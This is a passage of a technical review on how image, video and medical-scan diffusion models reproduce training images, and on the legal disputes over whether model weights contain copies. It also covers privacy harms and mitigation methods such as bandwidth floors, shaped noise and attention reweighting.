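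Models can also reproduce images that are not duplicated in the training data. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of training images they could recover fell only from 1,280 to 986.

Kim and No found another kind of duplication, inside the encoded prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes captions with CLIP's text encoder, which summarises the whole caption in an end marker. The encoder takes 77 tokens and fills unused positions by repeating that marker. All previously reported memorised captions had fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 near-copies of the summary. When Kim and No blanked out the vectors for the caption's own words, the outputs still had an average SSCD similarity of 0.42 to the original outputs. When they instead blanked out the end marker and its repeats, the similarity fell to 0.04, though the images were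 also badly degraded.

They support this account by noting that near-exact copying largely disappeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pads prompts differently. *You Don't Need All That Attention* attributes the decline in version 2.0 to removing duplicates from the training data. The 2.x versions changed both the encoder and the data, so comparing versions cannot separate the two causes. Kim and No's tests on version 1.4 are better evidence because changing the padding reduced copying with no change to the training data.

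### Templates, characters and style

Removing duplicates misses images that are only partly the same. Online shops often place many different designs on one product photograph, producing thousands of pictures with the same background. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, looked for these fixed templates in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They collected 108 generic product names from shopping sites, added a few simple descriptions and generated 11,400 images. They used software to mask the area where the design would go and search for outputs that matched elsewhere, and they also checked the images by eye. They found 67 templates, with at least one for 43 of the 108 names. Some templates included the face of a real human model, although the prompt asked only for an item of clothing.

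| Prompts | Generator | Images per prompt | What counted as a copy | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 random training captions | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1 | SSCD above 0.5 to any of 12 million images | 1.9% |
| 350,000 captions of the most duplicated images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 500 | Near-exact copy of the whole image | 0.03% |
| 1,000 captions of the most duplicated images | Imagen | 500 | Near-exact copy of the whole image | 2.3% |
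| 108 product names | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | about 100 | A shared template | 40% |

The last rate applies to prompts chosen because they were likely to return a template. Yarkoni and colleagues searched a log of 7.13 million prompts entered into Midjourney, a commercial generator, and found their product names in 0.18% of them. They ran 35 short prompts picked from this log and a similar one for Stable Diffusion, and 15 returned a template. They describe this test as preliminary.

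The patch version of the theory can explain a template with a new design on it. Patches from the fixed background occur in thousands of training images, while each design occurs in few, so the background can come out unchanged around something new. The exact field for whole images cannot explain this, because it would return the stored photograph with its original design. Nobody has tested the patch explanation on Stable Diffusion, but it would fit the finding in *You Don't Need All That Attention* that version 2.0, trained on data without duplicates, still reproduced templates for 96 of Webster's 500 captions.

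Yarkoni and colleagues also found outputs that mixed parts of several photographs, such as a tattoo from one and hair from another. They asked 70 volunteers whether outputs contained elements copied from a source image, and the volunteers' answers largely matched the researchers' labels.

Nasr and colleagues generated an obvious likeness of a well-known politician but did not count it as a copy, because its distance to every training image was above 0.3. A network can learn a face or a cartoon character from hundreds of images without reproducing any of them, and no single image needs to dominate the average for this to happen.

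Style is harder to separate from content. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the titles of paintings and the names of about 20 artists. The results ranged from close reproductions of famous works to pictures that shared only the artist's style. They left style out of their definition of copying because they considered it too subjective.

### Newer image generators

Most measurements come from models released in 2022. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026) still tests its method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Kim and No write that researchers have not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which are flow-matching models built on transformers.

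The few results on newer models point to less copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* ran Webster's 500 captions through Stable Diffusion 3.0, and only 39 gave an SSCD score above 0.3, a much lower threshold than the 0.7 it used for the older models. But Webster selected those captions because they made version 1.4 reproduce training images. A model trained on different data may have memorised other images that these captions would not reveal.

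Yarkoni and colleagues took the product names that had made Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce templates and tried them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three reproduced some templates, though less than the older models did. The researchers show examples but give no rates. In one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer returned the template but kept the pose of the person in it.

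None of these studies repeated the 175-million-image search on a newer model, and for many models outsiders could not do so because they lack the training data. Nasr and colleagues needed the training set both to choose captions and to confirm copies, and Midjourney, for example, does not disclose its training data. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that Midjourney 6 appears to have memorised, but these examples do not show how often the model copies. The studies also leave out the image generators built into chat assistants, so they do not measure how often those return training images.

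### Video generators

*Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) showed examples of copying by video generators and suggested that such models may copy more than image generators do because they train on less data. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues measured how often video generators copy. They prompted four text-to-video models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public video collection. They also tested RaMViD, which takes no prompt and was trained on a smaller collection.

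They measured content and motion separately. For content, they compared each frame of an output with each frame of a training video and kept the highest SSCD similarity, so one copied frame was enough for a high score. For motion, they calculated how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame and compared these movements over three consecutive steps. They excluded camera pans and still shots, because their motion looks alike in any two videos. This raised the chance that the motion score ranked a video people judged to be copied above one they judged not to be, from 76% to 97%.

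| Model | Outputs with copied content | Outputs with copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD (no prompt) | 45.0% | 23.8% |

These rates are high partly because the captions were those most likely to cause copying, the SSCD threshold was only 0.4, and taking the maximum over all pairs of frames gave each video many chances to exceed it. RaMViD's 45% did not depend on chosen captions, but its small training set makes copying more likely. Chen and colleagues also gave ModelScope captions known to cause copying in Stable Diffusion, the image model it was built on, and 15.4% of outputs reproduced images from Stable Diffusion's training data. Further training on video had not erased what the image model had memorised. All five models are several years old, so the rates do not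 describe current video generators.

### Medical scans

Hospitals have few scans to train on and a strong reason to avoid reproducing them, because researchers often propose synthetic scans as a way to share data without exposing patients. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) cites a study in which diffusion models reproduced 59% of a small set of angiography images and 33% of a larger set of knee scans.

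In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) summarise a later study by Dar and colleagues covering several kinds of scan. The models copied more than 37% of the patient records in the training data, and nearly 70% of the samples they generated were copies of a patient's scan. A minority of patients therefore accounted for most of the output.

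The usual measures of copying fail on brain scans because networks trained on everyday photographs barely distinguish one brain from another, and pixel comparisons can miss copies that are slightly shifted or rotated. Scardace and colleagues count an output as a copy if it shows the same anatomy as a training scan, allowing for small changes in position, brightness and noise, because the folds of the brain can identify a person. They trained a network to approximate a standard measure of structural similarity without needing the two scans to be aligned.

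Diffusion models seem to copy scans more than other generators do. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites work by Akbar and colleagues, who found more memorisation in diffusion models than in StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), on brain scans and chest X-rays. Dar and colleagues found that other kinds of generator also reproduced training scans, but the copies were lower in quality and harder to recognise. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how recognisable the copies are. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) reports that, in a collection of chest X-rays, the traces left in captions when staff remove identifying details also make memorisation more likely.

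### How much of this the collapse theory explains

Somepalli and colleagues report that none of the images generated from the 9,000 random captions matched the training image its caption came from, and that the 170 close matches were to other training images. Like Kim and colleagues' results with ordinary prompts, these results are inconsistent with the exact solution, which would have returned the captioned image nearly every time.

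The theory is better at predicting which images are at risk. Copying is common in models trained on small sets, and in large models it is more likely for duplicated images, as the weights imply. The three unique images from Imagen also fit the theory, because an image far from all the others dominates the weighted average at a wider bandwidth. The theory predicts only relative risk, not how many copies of an image are needed before a trained network returns it.

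Networks also appear to retain something of most training images. Nasr and colleagues tested whether they could tell from a model's error on a noisy image if that image had been in its training set. On CIFAR-10 they identified 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, although generating a million images had recovered only 2.5% of the data set. The test worked best at intermediate noise, where Kaiser and Kollmann later found the largest gap between training and held-out images. A network that had moved partway towards the exact solution would behave like this, slightly favouring its training images in general and reproducing a few.

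A comparison with GANs suggests that the weighted average is not the only cause. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, so its training does not aim at the exact field. Nasr and colleagues recovered 361 CIFAR-10 images from a GAN, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 they had recovered from diffusion models. If the two kinds of model memorised images independently, the overlap would be about 10. Some images are evidently easier to memorise whatever the training method, but Nasr and colleagues leave open why.

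## Whether a model that can reproduce an image contains a copy of it

Researchers have recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion by entering the right captions, although its parameter file contains nothing that an image viewer could open. People disagree about whether the parameters contain copies of those images. The answer can matter a lot in copyright law, because if the parameters contain copies, a company that distributes the model also distributes the copies, even if no user ever generates one.

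### Two arguments about the parameters

The argument that the parameters store a copy has four premises:

1. Given a caption and some random noise, the model returns a near-copy of a training image.
2. The caption is only a few words long and the noise has no connection with the image, so neither can supply its detail.
3. The detail must therefore come from the parameters.
4. Anything from which a general procedure can restore a work contains a copy of it, whatever the format.

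JPEG files are a familiar example of the fourth premise. A JPEG stores numbers from which any image viewer can calculate a close approximation to the picture, and it counts as a copy of the photograph even though it holds no pixel values.

The opposing argument also starts from how the model works:

1. Training adjusts parameters that all the images share, and the finished model includes none of the image files.
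2. There are far too few parameters to hold the images.
3. Something that does not hold a work is not a copy of it, so a copy first comes into existence when someone runs the model and it returns one.

The second premise is true of the training set as a whole, which is too large to fit in the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has roughly 900 million parameters in its main network and was trained on more than two billion images. At four bytes per parameter, that is less than two bytes per image, and a single uncompressed pixel takes three. The model could still store a few images, since a hundred pictures compressed to 100 kilobytes each would need about 0.3% of the space its parameters take up.

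Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining regurgitation* that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that models memorise at extremely low rates. A model with a low rate can still store some copies. In a 2025 report, the Copyright Office cited a reply by the researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who hold that learned patterns range from very abstract to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorised data.

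The argument for storage depends heavily on its second premise. A flow model that adds no fresh noise can run backwards, from a finished picture to a starting noise. Running it forwards from that noise returns nearly the same picture, even if the network never trained on it. A model's ability to output an image is therefore not enough to show that the model stores it, because the starting noise may carry the image, just as a reference picture does. Recovering an image is evidence of storage only if the request is too short to contain the image and the starting noise is random. The images extracted from Stable Diffusion meet both conditions, since the researchers supplied only captions and random noise.

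For those images, the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a copy. No experiment can settle that.

### What the exact solution adds

One way to build a generator that follows the exact empirical field is to keep a bank of reference images and compute the weighted average from them, as Curvo and colleagues do. The bank holds the images themselves, so deleting one removes it from every later average.

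The other way is to train a network. Suppose it has perfectly learned the velocity field for a caption that belongs to a single training image s. The velocity at every point leads straight to s, so one evaluation of the network recovers the image. For that caption, the network has the same inputs and outputs as a program that stores s in a folder.

The exact solution also shows that a model can be statistical and still contain copies. It is a statistical estimate, the best prediction under squared error, and it returns only stored images. Calling a network's contents statistical therefore doesn't settle whether it contains copies. But trained networks usually depart from the exact solution, and most training captions do not return their image. If a network contains copies at all, it contains copies of only some of its training images.

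The law may still treat a system that retrieves stored works differently from one that reproduces them from its parameters. For text systems, Rijo argues that when a chatbot fetches an article and repeats it, a dispute is about the index and the product, whereas reproduction from parameters brings in the training data and the model.

### Attribution decay

Whether a typical output depends on any particular training image is a separate question, which Zheng Dai and David Gifford studied in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026). The obvious test is to remove one image, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Repeating this for every image takes too much computing, so earlier researchers estimated each image's influence instead.

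According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai and Gifford avoided retraining by building a "diffusion ensemble" from many small components, each trained on a different subset of the data. Switching off every component trained on a given image leaves a model that was not trained on it. They trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including CIFAR-10 and the art collection ArtBench. By standard measures, the ensembles' images were about as good as those of 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data.

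For each generated image, they then produced every alternative version, each made with a different piece of the training data removed. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original to the most different alternative, so it measures the largest effect of any single removal.

The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, whether the comparison was of pixels or meaning. With large sets, removing any one image, all the work of one artist or every photograph of one person often left the output unchanged. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example from a model trained on the work of 744 artists. The example includes one alternative picture for each artist left out of the training set.

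An ensemble might behave differently from an ordinary model, so Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale. The decay appeared in these too. It persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single item, and when they kept the number of passes through the data constant. It also appeared in models trained with captions or class labels.

This is further evidence that trained models depart from the exact solution. Under the exact field, each output is a stored image, and removing that image makes the path end at a different one. The radius would then be at least the distance to the nearest other stored image. In high dimensions, that distance shrinks very slowly as the data set grows. With an effective dimension of 30, it would fall by only about a fifth between 256 and 160,000 images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a more extreme version of the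 same result when they compared networks trained on separate halves of a data set.

Dai argues that if removing an image does not change an output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to that image. This holds for images with nothing similar in the training set, but not for duplicates. If a set contains 100 copies of a photograph and the model reproduces it, removing one copy leaves 99, and the output stays the same. By this test, the output cannot be attributed to any of the copies, although it plainly reproduces the photograph. Most of the images researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates.

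Dai told Yavuz that a model might still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* even if developers removed the painting from the training data, because parodies and glimpses of it would remain in other pictures. Yavuz suggests that one could then argue in court that there was no infringement. However, copyright can also cover indirect copying, such as copying a painting from a postcard.

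Attribution decay and extraction are also compatible because the decay is a general trend across outputs, and the rare exceptions that extraction looks for would hardly affect it. The largest training set in Dai and Gifford's study is thousands of times smaller than those of commercial generators, so applying the result to commercial generators means extrapolating the power law.

Gifford thinks the result bears on fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, and on whether outputs count as derivative works. He also says companies would have to change their models to show that their outputs are not derived from particular people or items. Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes more narrowly that courts will need other methods to determine whether a resemblance comes from copying or coincidence. Reliable attribution would let them do this, but he expects it to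 fail for the models that matter. The study also leaves open whether developers may copy images to train on them, since they make those copies whether or not any one image affects the outputs.

### Opposite rulings in London and Munich

In November 2025, courts in England and Germany gave opposite answers to the storage question within a week of each other. In the English case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, over copying during training, but abandoned those claims at the end of the trial. It kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies. Getty argued that distributing the model in the UK infringed copyright because making the weights would have been an infringement if it had been done there (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

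In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim in the High Court on 4 November 2025. The legal bulletin IRIS Merlin quotes her finding that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She compared the model with a memory chip. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* explains that an earlier case had held that a chip is an infringing copy only while it contains the copied work.

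According to a passage in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), the question in this ruling was whether something that "never contains or stores those copies" can be an infringing copy. Getty argued that it was enough for the copying to coincide with the making of the model. That argument does not depend on recovering any photograph from the weights, so the ruling does not test the strongest argument that a model stores its training images.

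In a further ruling on 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a novel point on which reasonable lawyers may differ. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Stability AI had lost on some trade mark claims involving watermarks, and she refused it permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was to hear Getty's appeal in 2026. The High Court's interpretation stands unless the Court of Appeal rejects it.

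In the German case, GEMA, which represents composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the Munich I Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025 and rejected OpenAI's reliance on the German exception for text and data mining. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in the models and treated this memorisation as reproduction under copyright law. It thus accepted the fourth premise of the argument for storage. IRIS Merlin reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing nine lyrics in outputs and in the model itself. OpenAI appealed in December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

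The Munich court applied the same reasoning to a music generator, Suno, on 31 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court found the model had memorised six well-known songs and reproduced them in response to fairly simple prompts. Suno argued that its parameters held only learned patterns. According to Conventus Law, GEMA replied with essentially the argument from missing detail: the prompts contained lyrics, a style tag and a title, but no melody or harmony, so the music had to come from the model.

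GEMA ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times. More attempts make a chance resemblance more likely, so the evidence is stronger when many of them give the same result than when only one does. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The judgment was not yet enforceable and the damages were undecided when JUVE Patent published *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*.

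Other European cases involve copies outside the model's parameters. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026 in a stock photographer's suit over the LAION data set, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. A court could impose liability for outputs without finding that the model stores anything.

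### American cases against image generators

Neither of the two main US cases against image generators has reached a ruling on infringement. Artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023, and copyright claims are proceeding against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether to decide the case without a trial and whether the artists can sue as a class. He has not set a trial date.

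Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney in another California court. According to Сизов (2026), the studios allege that Midjourney's models can generate characters the studios own, such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson, and Midjourney says fair use permits the training. A new picture of Darth Vader need not match any training image, so the studios could prove that outputs copy a character without proving that the parameters store a training image.

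If the copy in an output first arises when a user enters a prompt, Midjourney can argue that the user made it. The studios therefore also accuse the company of contributing to infringement by others. Midjourney has asked the judge to reject that claim, citing a Supreme Court decision from March 2026 that limited the liability of internet providers. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

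A procedural order could produce better evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, including captions. Outside researchers have lacked this data. The experts could use it to run the same large search on Midjourney's models that was done on Stable Diffusion.

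US courts can also find infringement in training without deciding what a model contains. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training its legal research service on Thomson Reuters material (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). The result does not decide the artists' claims, because Ross's product was not an image generator and fair use depends on the facts of each case.

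### Harm to the people in the pictures

Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer or an agency, not to the person in the picture. A developer could license every photograph it trains on and still release a model that reproduces somebody's face without their consent. Gizmodo warned in 2023 that image generators can reproduce private and sensitive images scraped from the web as well as copyrighted ones. Many of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion show recognisable people.

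A model's output can harm someone's privacy whether or not the parameters contain a copy of their image. A patient whose brain scan appears in an output is equally exposed under the English court's view and the Munich court's. The output need not be a close copy, because a face in a new pose can still identify someone. A low average rate of copying also does little for the person whose picture is reproduced.

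Someone can also learn private facts without recovering an image. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's scan was in the training set learns that the person has the disease. Nasr and colleagues showed that such detection is possible with a test that identified most of the training images of CIFAR-10 models.

Attribution decay offers some privacy protection. If an output would be the same without any of a person's photographs, it reveals nothing that only those photographs could show. But each image has the most influence in small training sets, so the protection is weakest for collections of medical scans, which are often small and contain some of the most sensitive images.

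## Ways to prevent copying, and what they cost

The argument that these models copy stored images has five steps, and a remedy only has to prevent one of them. Developers can change the weighted average, the way the network trains, or the captions and prompts that select an image. They can also search for copies after generation and discard them.

The harm a remedy does to a generator is hard to measure because copies of real photographs score well on the usual quality measures. A remedy that replaces copies with equally good new pictures can therefore appear to make a generator worse. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) warns that copying can also inflate CLIP scores, which measure how well an image fits its prompt, and says to expect a small drop after a successful remedy.

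### Keeping the average from collapsing

The simplest change is a floor on the bandwidth. The kernel narrows as usual until the bandwidth reaches a value b, and then stops narrowing. Take the two stored examples at -1 and +1 again. At bandwidth h, their weighted average is

m = tanh(z/h^2)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from -1 to +1. The rescaled point z always moves towards m, so with the floor in place each path ends where z = tanh(z/b^2).

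| Floor b | Where the paths end |
|---|---|
| 0 | -1 or +1 |
| 0.5 | -0.999 or +0.999 |
| 0.8 | -0.88 or +0.88 |
| 0.9 | -0.70 or +0.70 |
| 1 or more | 0 |

A floor of 0.5 still gives near-perfect copies. At 0.8, each output blends 94% of one example with 6% of the other, which for two photographs would look like a faint double exposure. There are still only two distinct outputs, and a higher floor moves both towards the blurred mean of the examples.

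Scarvelis and colleagues get more variety with a different kind of smoothing. They shift the noisy image by M small random amounts, compute the weighted average at each shifted position, and take the mean of the results. Late in the flow, each weighted average is the stored example nearest to the shifted position, so the output is the mean of M stored examples, possibly with repeats. With M = 4 and two stored examples at -1 and 1, the output can be -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They prove that, for any data, outputs approach such means as the sampling steps get smaller, and that groups of similar examples get more weight than groups of dissimilar ones.

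They tested the method on photographs of butterflies at 128 by 128 pixels. It scored 0.011 on the kernel inception distance, where lower is better, against 0.022 for a diffusion model that had trained for about five hours. The generated butterflies had softer details than real ones. The kernel inception distance is a form of MMD, so a generator that returned its training images would also do well on it.

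The method suits butterfly pictures because they line up, so their average still looks like a butterfly. Scarvelis and colleagues do not expect most photographs to average this well. For celebrity portraits, they averaged latents instead of pixels and discarded any output identical to a training image. They did not report how close the remaining portraits were to the training set. Their image experiments could start as late as t = 0.98, from a stored picture with very little noise, so any novelty had to come from blending that picture with its close neighbours.

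Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function for Generalization in Diffusion Models*, train a network with softer weights on the stored examples. Their first method withholds the noise level from the network. Each example's weight then depends on how likely the noisy image is given that example, at the noise level that fits it best. The weight is roughly proportional to 1/r^(d-2), where r is the distance to the example and d is the number of dimensions. This falls more slowly with distance than a Gaussian kernel. But in 3,072 dimensions, an example 1% farther away than another still gets about 10^13 times less weight, so the method delays collapse without preventing it.

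Their second method divides the exponents by a temperature that rises as the noise falls, and averages over the 30 or 100 nearest training images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an FID of 6.5. With 100 neighbours and strong softening, the FID rose to 50.8 when they chose neighbours by pixel distance, but only to 8.0 when they used a recognition network's features.

They conclude that choosing neighbours by features allows stronger smoothing without loss of quality. But the smoothing may have had little effect, because they still computed the weights from pixels. Pictures with similar features can be far apart in pixels, so the neighbours may have received almost no weight. That would also explain why the FID with feature neighbours stayed between 8.0 and 8.4 at every strength they tried.

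Their test for novelty divided the FID against test images by the FID against training images and treated a lower ratio as better generalisation. This test is inconclusive, because Marion and Wu found that the two FIDs stay almost equal even while a network starts to copy. The pictures from a network trained on 1,000 cats and 200 caracals are more persuasive, but they are only examples. The ordinary network copied its training images, while the softened one produced, for instance, a grey cat with a caracal's face and short ears.

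### Noise that follows the data

Another remedy accepts that one example may get all the weight and changes what the flow does next. Bamberger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Carré du champ flow matching*, replace the usual mixture of image and noise with

x_t = t x_1 + ((1 - t) I + t Γ^(1/2)) x_0

The identity matrix I leaves the noise unchanged, and Γ describes how the close neighbours of x_1 differ. At t = 0, the noise is equally strong in every direction. By t = 1, noise remains only in the directions in which the neighbours differ, and the output is x_1 + Γ^(1/2) x_0, a stored example with a small random change.

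In the row of 50 exposures described earlier, neighbouring pictures differ only in brightness. Ordinary noise would add grain to a stored exposure, but noise shaped by Γ makes it slightly brighter or darker, which gives a plausible new exposure. This works for any data that lie near a smooth surface, because a short step towards a neighbour stays close to the surface. Bamberger and colleagues use only the strongest directions in Γ and scale it down so that the steps stay short.

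In tests on recordings of walking fruit flies (372 numbers per recording), leaving some ordinary noise in the outputs gave no better compromise between quality and novelty than stopping plain flow matching at the right time. The shaped noise improved both quality and novelty.

On CIFAR-10 subsets of fewer than 10,000 images, plain flow matching eventually memorised every training image, while the new method memorised a few per cent. The new method also had a better FID late in training. The two methods were about equal on larger subsets and before plain flow matching began to copy. In the CIFAR-10 test, an output counted as a copy only if it was less than a fifth as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. An output a fifth of the way from one training image to the next would count as new. The new method adds small changes of this kind, so the true share of near-copies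 may be higher.

Another test used 1,000 celebrity portraits in the latent space of Stable Diffusion. After 5,000 passes through the data, the FID was 10.9 with shaped noise and 13.1 without it, but Bamberger and colleagues did not report how many of the generated images were copies.

The method depends on having close neighbours. On artificial data shaped like doughnuts, the number of examples it needed to maintain quality grew exponentially with the doughnut's dimension. When neighbours are far apart, a straight line towards one of them leaves the curved surface on which the data lie, and Γ no longer describes plausible changes.

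### A penalty on abrupt fields

The exact field copies because it changes abruptly between stored examples. Ruthotto and Treister penalise such changes directly. At each flow time, they choose the field u that minimises

(1/2) average of ||u - u_N||^2 + (λ/2) ∫ ||∇^k u||^2 dx + (μ/2) ∫ ||u||^2 dx

Here u_N is the exact empirical field, and the average is over noisy versions of the training examples. The middle term integrates the squared derivatives of order k over the whole space, so it is large for a field that bends sharply. The weight λ may change with time, and μ is tiny or zero.

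They prove that this works if the training points are in general position and 2k > D, where D is the number of coordinates. For k = 2, general position means that the points do not all lie on one line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Under these conditions, exactly one field is best at each time, and moving the training points slightly changes that field only slightly, even near t = 1. The exact field lacks this stability, because moving a stored example by a distance ε changes the exact velocity near it by ε/(1 - t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

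The condition on k follows from the penalty on a narrow bump. A bump of height 1 and width ε adds about ε^(D - 2k). If 2k is greater than D, this grows as the bump narrows, which prevents the best field from singling out each training point. If 2k is less than D, narrow bumps add almost nothing, and with a bounded λ the best field approaches the one that memorises. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the condition requires derivatives of order 1,537 or higher. Ruthotto and Treister suggest that a λ that grows fast enough might also work, but their proofs do not cover this.

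Their experiments used six distributions in one or two dimensions, with k = 2 for the main results. They scored the outputs by total variation distance, which is 1 for a pure copier, so this is one of the few tests whose quality measure detects copying. With 3,000 training points, the error was between 0.03 and 0.16. It was mostly well below the error of a carefully tuned kernel density estimate on the two distributions concentrated near curves, and at most slightly above it on the other four. Without the penalty, the error rose towards 1 as they refined the grid on which they computed the velocity field. The guarantee covers the velocity field but not yet the distribution of outputs, and nobody has shown that the approach works for images.

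### Stopping early and changing the training schedule

Stopping training early doesn't reduce image quality if quality peaks before copying begins, as it did for Bonnaire and colleagues' larger sets of portraits. Bamberger and colleagues show why a single stopping time may not suit a whole data set. They trained a network on two circles of different sizes, with eight points on each. Late in training, the network drew the small circle well, but its outputs for the large one, where the points are farther apart, had collapsed onto the training points. The network trained on the fruit-fly recordings also copied the most isolated ones first. A developer who stops early enough to avoid copying unusual images may therefore have to accept poorer versions of common ones.

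Vu and colleagues changed how often a network trains at each noise level. They continued training existing models on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of Pokémon and flowers, with more of the training on noisier inputs. They report less memorisation, yet their main result is that outputs moved closer to the training images. They measured each output's average distance to all the training images, but this average cannot show whether copying fell or rose. The blurred mean of the training images has the lowest average squared distance to them, while an exact copy of an unusual image can be far from most of the others.

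### Fewer duplicates and more varied captions

Removing duplicates gives a repeated image the same weight as any other. Ruthotto and Treister cite a 2024 paper by Esser and colleagues on large flow-based image generators as evidence that this reduces copying. But it is not enough by itself, since Carlini and colleagues could still extract 77% as many images after removing near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retraining. Developers must also compare all the training images with one another and, if the model is already released, train it again, so the method suits new models better.

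Another option is to train on each image with several different captions. This can reduce copying in a trained network because each pairing of caption and image appears less often during training. It would not reduce copying under the exact solution, because each caption would still belong to only one image.

*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports a copy rate of 2.6% with varied prompts, compared with 7.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.2% for the best rival. The FID was 8.1, close to the best rival's 7.9, but the CLIP score was 23.1, while the other models scored between 27.8 and 33.2. Copying can inflate CLIP scores, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the rival with the 3.2% copy rate also scored at least 27.8. Some of the reduction in copying probably came from following the prompt less closely. The copy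 rates also come from a detector introduced in the same paper.

### Weakening a prompt's hold on one image

For a finished model, the remedies that add the least computation change how it uses a prompt. Kim and No alter the encoded prompt, including the end marker that Stable Diffusion repeats as padding. This adds almost no running time, and they report little loss of quality. Another method produced images less similar to the training images, but they matched the prompt less closely and had lower visual quality. *You Don't Need All That Attention* uses a statistical test to find the positions in a prompt that attract unusual attention, weakens the attention there, and steers the image away from the original prediction.

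In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in more detail. During the first five of 50 steps, their method spreads the attention on each prompt token over neighbouring tokens. Throughout generation, it doubles the weight of the prompt's own words and cuts the weight of the padding to a tenth. This is meant to break the prompt's link to one image while keeping the meaning of its words.

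The table shows results for 340 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy training images. SSCD measures similarity to the training image. ImageReward scores come from a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. In some versions, Joo and colleagues rescaled the attention weights so that they still summed to one.

| Attention | SSCD | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.547 | 0.303 | 0.06 |
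| Partly evened out across the prompt, rescaled | 0.356 | 0.288 | 0.04 |
| Spread to neighbours, rescaled | 0.331 | 0.279 | -0.02 |
| Spread to neighbours, not rescaled | 0.209 | 0.269 | -0.26 |
| Reweighted only, not rescaled | 0.205 | 0.260 | -0.37 |

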